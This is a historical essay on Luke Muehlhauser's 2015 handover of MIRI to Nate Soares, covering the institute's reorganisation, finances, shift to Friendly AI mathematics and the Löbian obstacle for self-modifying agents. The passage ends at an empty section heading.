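# Luke Muehlhauser's 2015 departure from MIRI and the handover to Nate Soares

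## What the announcement said and left out

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than humans. Luke Muehlhauser was its Executive Director from November 2011 to the end of May 2015. On 6 May 2015 he told MIRI's supporters that he was leaving for a research post at GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and that Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, would replace him on 1 June. MIRI later announced that Soares had handed the lead role to Malo Bourgon, who had run the institute day to day for many years.

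Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a name it kept until January 2013. At first, the institute stated in its tax filings that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology. "Friendly AI" was the early term for an AI that can rewrite itself and still keep humane values. Most people now call the technical work on that problem alignment research. The institute also did much besides research. From 2006 it ran an annual public conference, the Singularity Summit, which it sold in December 2012. It supported LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning that Yudkowsky started in 2009, and it taught rationality until a separate body, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR),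 took that over in 2012.

MIRI did both technical and strategic research. Technical research uses mathematics and computer science to study how to make a highly capable AI reliably pursue intended goals. Soares's stock example was a program that makes as much diamond as possible, which he said he could not write even with unlimited computing power. Strategic research is about how AI will develop and which interventions would help. Few other organisations worked on either. One was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed until it closed in 2024. Another was the Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, which held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and then funded safety research. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, and that conference made the subject far more respectable in the year before Muehlhauser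 left.

### The letter

Muehlhauser's announcement, *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, is only about 400 words long. He gives one reason for leaving, his "passion for doing research". To support this, he writes that when the board asked him to become Executive Director in 2011, he was reluctant to give up his research position but wanted to do what best served MIRI's mission. He adds that GiveWell, like MIRI, is an excellent cultural fit for him and does important work.

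His stated reason is believable, because he went from running an institute to being a research analyst, and people who leave for status or power don't usually make that move. But he already had a taste for research in 2011, so it can't explain why he left in May 2015 and not a year earlier or later, and he doesn't discuss the timing. One guess is that MIRI had only recently gained a plausible successor, since Soares had been on the staff for little more than a year.

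In MIRI's *June 2015 Newsletter*, Muehlhauser repeated the news and linked to "further details on my transition to GiveWell". He may therefore have told people more at the time than the single reason in the letter, but searches have not turned up the linked page.

Muehlhauser says little about his own record. He says he is proud of what the team accomplished, that it built "a solid foundation", and that the research program "has picked up significant momentum". He gives no figures for either claim and does not mention the change of name, the budget, any research result or any failure. He could have listed the work that Soares described a few weeks later in *Taking the reins at MIRI*, but he chose to write a warmer and vaguer letter. Soares told readers about six papers he had written for the institute's technical agenda, and about a document on research priorities, tied to an open letter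 from the Puerto Rico conference, that cited the agenda extensively.

As for failures, Soares was franker than his predecessor within days of starting. He took questions on 11 June on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Asked for MIRI's biggest mistake, Soares replied that the old Singularity Institute "definitely made some obvious mistakes" and sent readers to a critique that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, had published in 2012. He then listed lessons that Muehlhauser had tried to pass on to him:

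- keep systematising, automating and outsourcing the busywork;
- always attack the biggest constraint, where most people try to do everything that seems important enough;
- rely less on explicit models you have built yourself, and more on advice from people who have already succeeded at something similar.

In the letter, Muehlhauser had promised to share with Soares everything he thought he had learned about running an effective research institute, and this list is the best public evidence of what those lessons were. We can also roughly infer from it what he thought had gone wrong before his time or early in it: too much staff time spent on chores, too many projects at once, and too much faith in home-made theory.

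### Why Soares, and who else

Muehlhauser wrote that Soares had the "unanimous support" of the board, himself included. He credited Soares with commitment to the mission, technical ability, a strong work ethic, speed in picking up new skills, working well with others, clear communication, a grasp of big-picture strategy and "other aspects of executive capability". Colleagues could have seen all of these over a year of working with him. The list does not include experience of running an organisation, and Soares wrote in his introduction that this was his first professional leadership role.

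Muehlhauser calls Soares "our top choice", which suggests that the board considered other people. He doesn't say who they were or whether the board looked outside MIRI. The board's unanimity means that no member held out against the final choice, but members could have argued at length before agreeing on it.

The letter has two promises in it, that Muehlhauser would go on supporting MIRI with money and that he would remain a close adviser. He sets no sum and no term. Soares confirmed the advising, and said the two of them had spent a lot of time in conversation over the previous few weeks. Muehlhauser also said he would keep writing about the future of AI on his personal blog. (By 2024 the blog was mostly lists of music and novels.)

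Muehlhauser closes by appealing for mathematicians, computer scientists and experienced executives. He expected the need for both researchers and executives to grow as he left and Soares moved out of research. The appeal reflected a real shortage, because Soares put the research team at three people in June, with a fourth due in August, and said that MIRI was then short of talent more than of money. In a group that small, making a researcher the director reduces the research it can do, and Muehlhauser comes close to admitting this in the letter.

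### How far to trust it

MIRI depended on donations, and some of the donors Muehlhauser was writing to might have wondered whether to keep giving. He, the board and Soares all had good reason to reassure them. The letter is good evidence of the new job, the dates, the board's public backing and the promises, because readers could check these or hold him to them. It is poor evidence of how well he had run MIRI, and no evidence of whether anyone had quarrelled over his departure. Few people list failures in a farewell to donors, so the fact that he names none is little evidence either way.

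The praise that followed has much the same weakness. On 11 May Krakovna (2015), in *MIRI's New Executive Director*, wrote on FLI's behalf that Muehlhauser had done "an awesome job", but she also called MIRI "our friends", and MIRI was a partner organisation of FLI. Soares wrote that MIRI had improved greatly under Muehlhauser's guidance, but an incoming director would be expected to say so. The Timelines chronology credits Muehlhauser with turning MIRI around, but one of the sources it cites for that judgement is the same one it cites for Soares's first day in the job. A fair assessment of Muehlhauser's tenure has to come from budgets, staff lists and publications.

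Muehlhauser dates the board's request to 2011 but twice refers to "the past three years", a phrase Krakovna also uses, perhaps taking it from him. According to the Timelines chronology, he joined the institute as an intern in April 2011 and became Executive Director that November. The chronology is a wiki, so it isn't an ideal source for the month, but the date fits his own "2011", and it also lists him answering readers' questions as the newly appointed director that December. So he served about three and a half years and rounded down. He went from intern to director in about seven months, and the research position he was sorry to leave was probably at the institute itself, though he doesn't name the employer.

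The handover date is better established. Muehlhauser gave it as 1 June in both the letter and the newsletter, and Soares wrote on Wednesday 10 June that he had taken over on Monday of the previous week, which was also 1 June. The chronology instead dates Soares's start to 3–4 June, roughly when his introduction appeared on LessWrong.

### What "GiveWell" meant in 2015

Muehlhauser told supporters he was going to GiveWell. The Timelines chronology lists his new employer as Open Philanthropy, and the staff page of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving lists him as joining it in 2015, but all three refer to the same job.

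Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched GiveWell in 2007 to find charities with strong evidence behind them and recommend them to donors of any size. In 2011 they added GiveWell Labs, which would consider any giving opportunity in any field. It worked with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and aimed its research at a few very large donors. In *Objections and Concerns About Our New Direction*, Karnofsky (2012) granted that GiveWell would have to rely more on intuition where results are hard to measure, and could become less systematic and less open as a result. He thought the risk was worth taking because the best opportunities may not be in the causes where results are easiest to measure. Without this change of direction, GiveWell would probably have had little reason to recruit the head of an AI-risk institute.

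The partners renamed the Labs work the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 but kept it inside GiveWell. It became a separate organisation on 1 June 2017, exactly two years after Muehlhauser started, and is now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy said it split from GiveWell because the two projects used very different criteria and, by 2016, most staff worked wholly or almost wholly on one or the other. In 2015, someone working on Open Philanthropy's questions could therefore truthfully call their employer GiveWell. Posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as lukeprog shortly before he started, Muehlhauser referred to "GiveWell (incl. OpenPhil)" and called himself a "soon-to-be GW staffer".

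In those forum comments, Muehlhauser came closest to giving a second reason for the move. He argued that GiveWell and Good Ventures liked to do their own research on a cause before directing money to it, so the slow growth of GiveWell's research staff limited how much they could fund. He said people with the right talents should seriously consider applying to do that research, at GiveWell or elsewhere. This was general advice, and he did not apply it to himself. But somebody who believed it, and who already preferred research to management, would have had a good argument for doing what he did.

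The letter also left out some history between MIRI and GiveWell. On 11 May 2012, while Muehlhauser was running the Singularity Institute, Karnofsky addressed a critique to it explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend it to donors. MIRI met Karnofsky again in October 2013 to discuss its strategy, and in January 2014 to discuss existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Muehlhauser was joining people who knew his work well and had publicly declined to endorse it. Hiring him was no sign that GiveWell had changed its mind about MIRI, though a donor who remembered 2012 might have wondered whether it had. When Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI, of $500,000 in August 2016, its staff recorded "strong reservations" about the technical research they had reviewed.

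### From analyst to grantmaker

For some years Muehlhauser did the research he had said he wanted to do. Coefficient Giving's staff page, *Luke Muehlhauser*, lists him as a Research Analyst and then a Senior Research Analyst, with investigations into the social sciences, global catastrophic risks, animal consciousness and forecasting. Much of this work had little to do with AI, which is consistent with his having missed research in general more than any one problem.

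He later moved into grantmaking on AI governance, the laws, standards and institutions that shape how companies and states build and use AI. He also sat on the board of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and resigned on 28 May 2024. Several people had recently left OpenAI over safety, and some observers wondered whether he was leaving for the same reason. Muehlhauser (2024) wrote in *Why I resigned from the Anthropic Board* that he was not. He explained that it had become increasingly complicated to fund organisations that work on US AI policy while helping to oversee a US frontier AI company. He also wrote that he had never held equity in Anthropic.

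By then he was running a team again, so the letter's description of a researcher who led only because the board asked him to fits 2015 better than his career as a whole. In summer 2026 he became Coefficient Giving's Managing Director for AI Governance and International Policy. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), published on 9 July, announced that US AI policy would go to Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a think tank in the same field. Muehlhauser had helped recruit Watney to take over that work, and he renamed his own team to make the division clear.

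## How Muehlhauser rebuilt the organisation

In February 2011, two months before Muehlhauser arrived as an intern, Karnofsky asked the Singularity Institute's staff what they were working on. Karnofsky's (2011) notes list many projects for a group that put its own spending at roughly $500,000 a year. Michael Vassar, the president, wanted to assemble a panel of experts to interpret research on subjects like nutrition. Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality. Other staff were trying to publish papers in academic venues, and a residential fellowship cost about $15,000 a month. The staff had no immediate plans for more funding, though they said Vassar's panel would need some.

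The Singularity Institute had already planned some of Muehlhauser's later changes when he took charge. In its *Strategic Plan* (2011), dated August, Vassar and his colleagues proposed to hand rationality training to another organisation so that the institute could concentrate on Friendly AI. They also planned basic housekeeping: audited accounts, a conflict-of-interest policy, a whistleblower policy, job descriptions and work logs. But they had no plan to sell the Singularity Summit, which they counted among their top priorities and hoped to expand outside the United States.

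### Karnofsky's critique and the reply

Karnofsky's 2012 critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, is mostly about the institute's theory of AI. In a separate part, Karnofsky wrote that he did not think the institute was the kind of organisation a donor should bet on, and that withholding money would probably do more for its mission than giving it. Muehlhauser replied point by point in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (July 2012) and conceded a good deal.

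Karnofsky complained that the institute had published an enormous amount without clearly answering his basic objections. Muehlhauser agreed that its arguments were often vague, and said the institute lacked the money and people to write them up. Karnofsky also saw few impressive endorsements. Muehlhauser said this was generally true and that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried very hard to get them.

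They disagreed more about how the institute should test itself. Karnofsky wanted feedback loops, meaning outside evidence of whether an organisation is any good, such as building a harmless product that people would pay for. Muehlhauser accepted the principle wherever it was feasible, but he thought that commercial products would distract from the mission and pointed out that a forecast about AI thirty years ahead can't be tested quickly. Karnofsky also suspected that the staff thought themselves unusually rational without much evidence. Muehlhauser admitted that staff, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality, and that the institute's leaders had often been "pretty irrational about organizational development", though he did not accept worldly success as the measure of rationality.

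The institute's daily work also didn't match its purpose. Karnofsky observed that its staff seemed to spend most of their time on LessWrong posts, rationality training and popular books, and little on AI theory. Muehlhauser replied that a research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and very able mathematicians who cared about the problem, and that the institute had to build a movement to get either. This is a reasonable defence of the institute's past work, but it also committed him to changing course once the movement was big enough.

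The last complaint was about a theft of $118,803, in a year when the institute's budget was $541,080. Karnofsky called it a major failure of hiring, internal controls or both. Muehlhauser explained that two former employees had taken the money and that the institute had won court judgments against both, but had so far recovered only several thousand dollars. It had since merged its bank accounts, and at least three staff members and the treasurer now checked them regularly. The institute still had no audit, but in the discussion under the reply, Muehlhauser said he was hiring a bookkeeper to prepare the books for an accountant to sign off on, and invited worried donors to earmark gifts for the purpose.

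He had been blunter in May, in a comment under Karnofsky's post, where he compared the institute before and after September 2011, when he and Louie Helm, the Director of Development, joined the staff. Before that date, he wrote, it had no working donor database and no work logs, hardly tracked what its projects cost, and ignored its accountant's recommendations. He said that *Nonprofits for Dummies* covered everything that had been missing. The institute now had all those systems and was following the accountant's advice, he wrote, but he claimed only that it was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function". Most of the advisers he telephoned on becoming director told him that nobody from the institute had asked for their advice before.

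The comparison gives the newcomers slightly too much credit. Muehlhauser lists "no strategic plan" among the faults of the period before September 2011, but the institute's strategic plan is dated August. He also acknowledged that Amy Willey, hired in December 2009, had already started monthly board meetings and financial reports, and had helped cancel programs that achieved little for their cost.

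Still, the strongest evidence in Muehlhauser's favour comes from Yudkowsky, who had good reason to defend the earlier years. Yudkowsky at first said that the improvements could not have happened without more funding. Muehlhauser disagreed, saying that most of them had cost very little and that the list of open research problems had taken him 16 hours. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky then explained that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation and knew it, that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either, and that donors' money had kept it going long enough to hire Muehlhauser.

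Muehlhauser's changes removed one of Karnofsky's objections to funding MIRI, but Karnofsky changed his mind mostly for other reasons. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he wrote that MIRI had improved its operations and dealt with some of his criticisms, particularly "a seeming lack of focus", but he listed this last among the secondary factors. He was influenced most by AI researchers' response to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and by reports from the Puerto Rico conference, because he had assumed that experts had strong counterarguments and now saw that they didn't.

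### From three activities to one

When Muehlhauser became director, the institute taught rationality, ran a conference and did research. It gave up the first two within about a year.

The institute first spun off its rationality training, as the 2011 plan had proposed. It had run two training camps in 2011, and during 2012 it incubated CFAR, with the two organisations' expenses and donations so mixed that MIRI later found them hard to separate. By 2013 CFAR had its own finances. Some donors who had supported the institute for its rationality work moved their giving to CFAR, as both sides had planned. Muehlhauser accepted losing these donors to get a narrower organisation.

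The conference was harder to give up because it drew about 1,000 people a year and brought in most of the income that didn't come from donations. But staff had told Karnofsky in 2011 that it was only slightly profitable, so the institute probably lost little money by selling it. After the sale, the institute no longer had to organise a large public event every year.

The buyer was Singularity University, which ran courses on new technologies for students and business leaders in Silicon Valley. On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had acquired the Summit, the "Singularity Institute" brand and the singularity.org web domain. The institute would help to produce the Summit in some later years. Singularity University did not give a price, and nobody can work it out from the institute's tax filings, which show asset sales of $332,324 in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013 but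 no breakdown of what it sold.

Most of the proceeds went into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team" rather than daily operations, according to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter*. This was a sensible precaution, because an organisation with a small reserve could easily have spent the money on salaries and rent and had neither a conference nor a research team a year later. In the same newsletter, Muehlhauser called the change the biggest shift in operations since the Summit began and declared the movement-building mission "Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research".

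The institute needed a new name because it had sold its brand and agreed to stop using the old one, to avoid confusion with Singularity University. On 30 January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). When announcing the change, MIRI said that researchers in particular had told its market research that they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name. They also warned that an organisation's activities can change, so its name should be general, as the names of university laboratories tend to be. Muehlhauser's team liked that "MIRI" was easy to spell and pronounce, and that the full name reflected the move towards technical research. They could not get the domain miri.org, so they settled for intelligence.org.

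### Repairs to the machinery

Muehlhauser's review of operations in MIRI's *2013 in Review* describes what running the organisation was like in mid-2012. One task would require two other things to be in place first, and those required four documents that did not exist. One document needed a payroll report that would not load, and another needed a cost estimate, though nobody had tracked costs. He ended up supplying the information from memory or by telephone.

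The repairs were mostly mundane:

- **Donor database.** With a few custom scripts, MIRI got a fairly accurate record of donations and connected it to its contact list and to the progress bar on its fundraising page.
- **Payroll.** It dropped two systems that Muehlhauser considered broken and moved to a newer one, ZenPayroll.
- **Time tracking.** Staff and contractors logged their hours in a program called Harvest, so MIRI could estimate how much time each major project took.
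- **Visas.** MIRI won an exemption from the annual cap on H-1B visas, which let foreigners take skilled jobs in the United States. It used the exemption for Malo Bourgon and Alex Vermeer, who both worked on operations.

MIRI also moved to a bigger office near the Berkeley campus. The board met less often, received a monthly summary instead, and left all but the highest-level decisions to executives and committees. The number of operations staff stayed roughly constant through these changes.

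Muehlhauser mainly regretted how much of his own and Helm's time the improvements had taken. By late 2013 Bourgon and, to a lesser extent, Vermeer were testing and introducing most of them, but for most of the year the executives had done much of this work themselves. He thought he should have looked harder for technically skilled operations staff by mid-2012 and given Bourgon more responsibility sooner. He had also run the on-site logistics at some research workshops to make sure everything went well, but later decided that somebody else should have done it, even if not quite as well. Yudkowsky was still describing Muehlhauser, Helm and Bourgon as the people running "all the administrative stuff" in October 2013, in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). Bourgon, who started with this sort of work, eventually became chief executive.

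Muehlhauser wanted numerical measures of progress and regular experiments to find out which strategies worked, but the repairs took up time, and he made almost no progress on either until the end of 2013. He blamed the shortage of executive time, but also himself, because he had never set deadlines. Working out how to measure progress had felt too abstract to put a date on, and other work had felt more urgent. A year and a half after Karnofsky criticised the institute for resisting feedback loops, it had a good payroll system but was only starting to try out ways of measuring its results.

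The volunteer program did poorly as well. More than 450 people had signed up on MIRI's volunteer website, but they contributed only about 25 hours a month in total, or about three minutes each. Many volunteer projects moved slowly or not at all, and Muehlhauser doubted that the site had been worth the time it took to build and maintain. Paid contractors, by comparison, worked more than 2,500 hours over the year.

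### The money

The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* show the change in the organisation quite clearly.

| Calendar year | Contributions | Program income | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $664,211 | $282,134 | $955,744 | $430,443 |
| 2012 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | $1,314,099 | $752,290 |
| 2013 | $1,329,419 | $1,203 | $702,093 | $1,778,189 |
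| 2014 | $1,237,556 | $6,794 | $947,787 | $2,186,119 |

Program income, which would include Summit tickets, almost vanished in 2013, and expenses fell by nearly half. At the end of 2011 the institute had enough net assets to cover between five and six months of spending at that year's rate, and by the end of 2014 it had enough for more than two years.

Muehlhauser warned, with good reason, against comparing donations across these years. Before 2013, some supporters donated less, or not at all, because they had bought Summit tickets. The 2012 figures include money for CFAR, and MIRI changed its accounting method during 2014. His review of 2013 also counts donations from March to February, so that each winter fundraiser falls within a single reporting year.

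Muehlhauser reported in the fundraising part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) that donations grew by about 75% in 2013. Much of the growth came from Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur and new donor, who gave XRP, a digital currency, worth about $525,000 at the time. Without that gift, growth would probably have been between 15% and 20%. Peter Thiel gave $250,000 and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $100,000. MIRI had begun to apply for grants late in the year but had not yet received any.

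Muehlhauser's team also asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came across MIRI. Of about 35 who answered, 21 named Yudkowsky's blog posts and four named his long fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. About half said they gave partly because the new technical research excited them. So Muehlhauser was raising money largely from an audience Yudkowsky had already built, though his own change of direction seems to have helped keep it.

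In 2014 MIRI raised $1,237,557. About $400,000 came from a summer fundraiser in which three large donors matched other people's gifts, and about $200,000 from a similar one in winter. A one-day Silicon Valley giving event brought in about $175,000, the Thiel Foundation gave $150,000 on top of its matching money, and McCaleb gave about $105,000. The total was slightly below the previous year's, and Muehlhauser attributed the fall to McCaleb's one-time gift in 2013. Donations from everyone else grew slightly.

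MIRI's fundraising target for the year from March 2014 was $1.7 million. Muehlhauser called it a "stretch" goal from the start, warned that MIRI might well miss it, and promised to spend more of his own time on fundraising. Soon afterwards he and his colleagues decided to focus on recruiting researchers instead, and he maintained that this was the right decision even though donations fell far short of the target.

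The defence is only partly persuasive. MIRI was spending less than it raised, so it did not have to make cuts when it missed the target, but Muehlhauser also admitted that the research program grew less in 2014 than he had planned.

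## The turn from outreach to mathematics

By the beginning of 2013 Muehlhauser's institute did only research, but he still had to decide which research to pursue. He and his colleagues spent dozens of hours on strategy between January and March and took advice from more than 20 people outside the institute. In April, *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (MIRI, 2013) announced that the institute would put much less effort into public outreach and give priority to the mathematics of Friendly AI.

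Cutting outreach was the easier decision because Muehlhauser's team doubted that more of it would do much good. FHI at Oxford had also stepped up its outreach on AI, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge was beginning to do the same, and MIRI could not match the prestige of either university.

Choosing between kinds of research took more argument. MIRI's introductory papers had been useful mainly to website visitors, and Bostrom's book would soon cover much of the same ground. Strategic research still seemed valuable, and Carl Shulman, a staff researcher, was to spend nearly all of 2013 on it. But very few people could do it well, and newcomers struggled to catch up because little of the existing analysis was written down clearly. Friendly AI also raised philosophical questions that were still too confusing to state precisely. MIRI put these off too, hoping to turn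 them into mathematics eventually, as Claude Shannon had done with the idea of information.

MIRI favored mathematics partly because Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else on the technical side of Friendly AI, which gave it an advantage over other groups. Academics were also likely to take up mathematics more readily than strategy, because a mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without sharing any of MIRI's opinions about AI. As evidence, MIRI pointed out that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on a draft of one result within hours after it appeared online. This was encouraging, but a quick comment takes far less work than doing research on the subject.

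Muehlhauser's reasons were broader than Yudkowsky's. In the October 2013 conversation with Karnofsky (transcribed in MIRI 2014), Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not dealing with the problem and that he did not expect it to start, so MIRI should just deal with it. Muehlhauser partly agreed, but he also thought that trying to build a Friendly AI would teach MIRI things about strategy that it could not learn by thinking alone, such as how much harder a Friendly AI is to build than any other kind. He also hoped that technical problems would attract exceptionally able people who would then think about strategy as well. His example was Paul Christiano, who came to the subject through a puzzle about using cryptography to confine an AI, then talked to Shulman for more than 200 hours and became, in Muehlhauser's view, one of the field's most useful strategists.

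Muehlhauser doubted that MIRI would build most of a Friendly AI itself, though he thought it might have to try if advanced AI came surprisingly soon and nobody better funded had taken the problem seriously. Most of his reasons for pursuing mathematics would hold even if no future AI used MIRI's theorems. This made the work less risky, but it also made it harder to say what would count as failure.

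### The Löbian obstacle

One problem MIRI hoped mathematicians would take up concerns an AI that can rewrite its own code or build a better AI to replace it. Its designers want it to do so only if the new version will keep the same goal. Yudkowsky wanted something like mathematical proof of this because errors accumulate. If each rewrite had an independent 1% chance of corrupting the goal, the goal would have only about a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites. A proof has no such chance of failure at each step, provided its axioms are true.

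Let T be a formal system (a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them) that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Mathematicians can code proofs as numbers, so T can express statements about what T itself proves. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if T proves the statement "if T proves P, then P", then T also proves P.

Anyone who relies on T presumably believes that whatever T proves is true, and would like to prove this in T. But T proves "if T proves P, then P" only for statements P that it proves anyway. For example, if T proved "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that 0 = 1, and nobody could trust anything it proved. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

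Löb's proof uses a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves L, then P". Suppose T proves L. Then T proves "if T proves L, then P". T also proves that T proves L, since checking a proof is arithmetic, so T proves P. This reasoning works inside T, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves P". Now assume that T also proves "if T proves P, then P". Together, these give "if T proves L, then P", which is L itself. So T proves L, and therefore P.

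Suppose an agent acts only when T proves that the action is safe, and it is considering a successor that follows the same rule with the same T. The agent can't check the successor's actions one by one, because if it could predict them all, the successor would be no cleverer than the agent. It has to argue in general that the successor will act only if T proves the action safe, and that whatever the successor does will therefore be safe. The agent can check the first claim easily from the successor's code. The second requires T to prove "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe" for actions the agent has never examined, and T can prove that only for actions it already proves safe. So the agent can't use this argument to approve a successor that trusts the same mathematics.

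The AI could approve a successor with weaker mathematics. If we add to T an axiom that whatever T proves is true, an AI using the stronger system can trust a successor that uses T. But that successor then faces the original difficulty, so each generation has to be mathematically weaker than the one before, even though it is meant to be an improvement, and the chain stops after finitely many generations.

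At MIRI's first research workshop, in November 2012, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász worked on a related limit, Alfred Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences. They found what MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls a "loophole": a language can describe the probabilities of its own sentences to within any margin of error, but not exactly. They proved that suitable probabilities exist but did not show how to compute them, and the result did not remove the Löbian obstacle.

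Yudkowsky and Herreshoff made more direct progress in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which Yudkowsky posted in June 2013. The paper gave two constructions for an endless chain of agents, each able to prove that it may switch on the next, without the strength of their mathematics ever falling below a fixed level. Both constructions had odd side effects. In one, the first agent can end up believing that standard set theory contradicts itself. The paper left open the main question of how to do the same for agents that reason with probabilities.

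Yudkowsky admitted that all this was very far from how a realistic AI would work. He defended it by arguing that someone who can't say how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power has no hope of designing a program that plays well on a real machine. A commenter objected that there are countless ways to model a self-improving AI, such as using the Chinese economy, and that work on any particular model was very unlikely to matter. The commenter thought that spreading rationality and concern for global welfare would do more good. Yudkowsky answered that even a flawed formal model is progress over having no model, because it lets people say exactly what it fails to do. Theory often does start this way, but that doesn't show that MIRI's model resembled the AI that people were going to build.

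Researchers still cite the obstacle, though it now looks less general than it did. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) lists it among the formal limits on AI that improves itself, and avoids it by requiring only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They sketch proofs that certain probabilistic agents would not prefer to modify themselves, but they find some of their own assumptions unsatisfying and think such theorems are far from giving much practical advice. Abram Demski had attended MIRI's July 2013 workshop, so the workshops drew in at least one person who was still working on the problem 12 years later.

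### Workshops before hiring

In early 2013 MIRI did not know how best to produce this sort of research, so it preferred workshops to hiring. A small workshop cost about $5,000 and let Muehlhauser see how people worked before offering them a job. The 2012 workshop had only narrowly supported the case for workshops. Its four participants spent most of their time proving that successive versions of Christiano's idea would fail, and a version that seemed to work turned up a day after they were due to finish.

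MIRI held five workshops in 2013. The first, in April, ran for three weeks with 12 participants, only five of whom stayed throughout. The participants made progress on Christiano's theory of truth, on Benja Fallenstein's approach to the Löbian obstacle, and on Patrick LaVictoire's work on programs that can read each other's source code and cooperate without becoming exploitable. The other four workshops lasted a week each, with between 8 and 13 people. The July workshop produced less per day than the April one. The last two, in November at Oxford and in December, led to seven short reports.

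In his account of the year's research in *2013 in Review*, which MIRI published early in 2014, Muehlhauser counted 35 researchers who had taken part. Between June and December, 227 people submitted serious applications to attend workshops. MIRI had judged 60 of them promising, with 47 applications still to process, and 23 of the 60 had already attended a workshop. MIRI had previously had little or no contact with about half of those 23, so the applications brought it roughly a dozen new researchers in half a year, a respectable number for a field that hardly existed.

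Most of the 35 workshop participants were beginners. Fifteen had a PhD, but only three held a university post at the level of assistant professor or above, and almost all were under 30 with few publications. Muehlhauser wanted more experienced people, who would know related results and how to write a paper that reviewers would accept. He was also disappointed by how little independent work on Friendly AI followed from the workshops. One exception was the work of the mathematician Nik Weaver, who visited a workshop for a day. He responded to the tiling paper with *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), which gave a different way for a formal system to verify its own soundness, and he later visited MIRI to work on its research problems.

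When Muehlhauser talked to the leading researchers MIRI most wanted, they complained most often that the institute's work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to follow without more effort than they cared to make. This was awkward for MIRI, which had chosen mathematics because academics could pick it up quickly.

He had also learned that researchers could study the open problems as ordinary mathematics, and he had found earlier academic work related to every one that Yudkowsky had described. This too counted against the April argument. But people who did not have Friendly AI in mind could work on something very close to the problem and produce nothing useful for it. If that is right, MIRI could not just hand its problems to mathematicians who did not share its concerns. It had to persuade them first, or hire people who already agreed.

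### What the new program produced

Muehlhauser thought that MIRI had published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as it had from 2000 to 2012, and possibly more. This is plausible because the earlier output was so small: a few non-technical works, some writing on decision theory, and three somewhat technical papers. He was counting only public work, and wrote that Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress in private over those 13 years than MIRI and its workshops made in 2013.

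MIRI released 10 technical papers and reports in 2013 and 14 in 2014. Seven of the 2013 releases were the very short reports from December, so output grew by more than the difference between the totals. However, Muehlhauser's count of 14 includes a series of blog posts. MIRI held only one workshop in 2014, partly to give its researchers time to write up the results they already had.

In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI's new focus had been "tested and validated" and that it was time to scale up. MIRI had made progress on many problems and saw no sign of running out of them. FHI, CSER and FLI were doing well at outreach, and MIRI had heard that AI researchers were starting to ask what technical work they and their students could do. These were good reasons to think that MIRI could produce more papers and that people might read them, but they weren't evidence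 that the papers would make AI safer, and Muehlhauser had no test for that.

The plan also changed MIRI's workshops. Newcomers had found it hard to contribute, so new research would come mainly from people who already knew the problems, and beginners would get tutorials. MIRI would put recruiting staff ahead of building a wider field when the two conflicted, because it was then the only place offering full-time jobs in Friendly AI research.

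At the end of 2013 MIRI had five full-time staff, and only Yudkowsky was a researcher. Muehlhauser defended this ratio by saying that good managers are easier to find than good researchers and can take over researchers' chores. Fallenstein and Soares, whom MIRI had found through the workshops, joined in April 2014, and LaVictoire followed in March 2015, which made four full-time researchers. MIRI was also paying for local study groups called MIRIx. By then there were 14 groups, and around 85 people had attended at least one meeting.

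Muehlhauser blamed the program's slow growth in 2014 mostly on having too few staff to start new recruiting efforts. Going from one researcher to four was a large change for MIRI, but it had taken two years.

### The technical agenda

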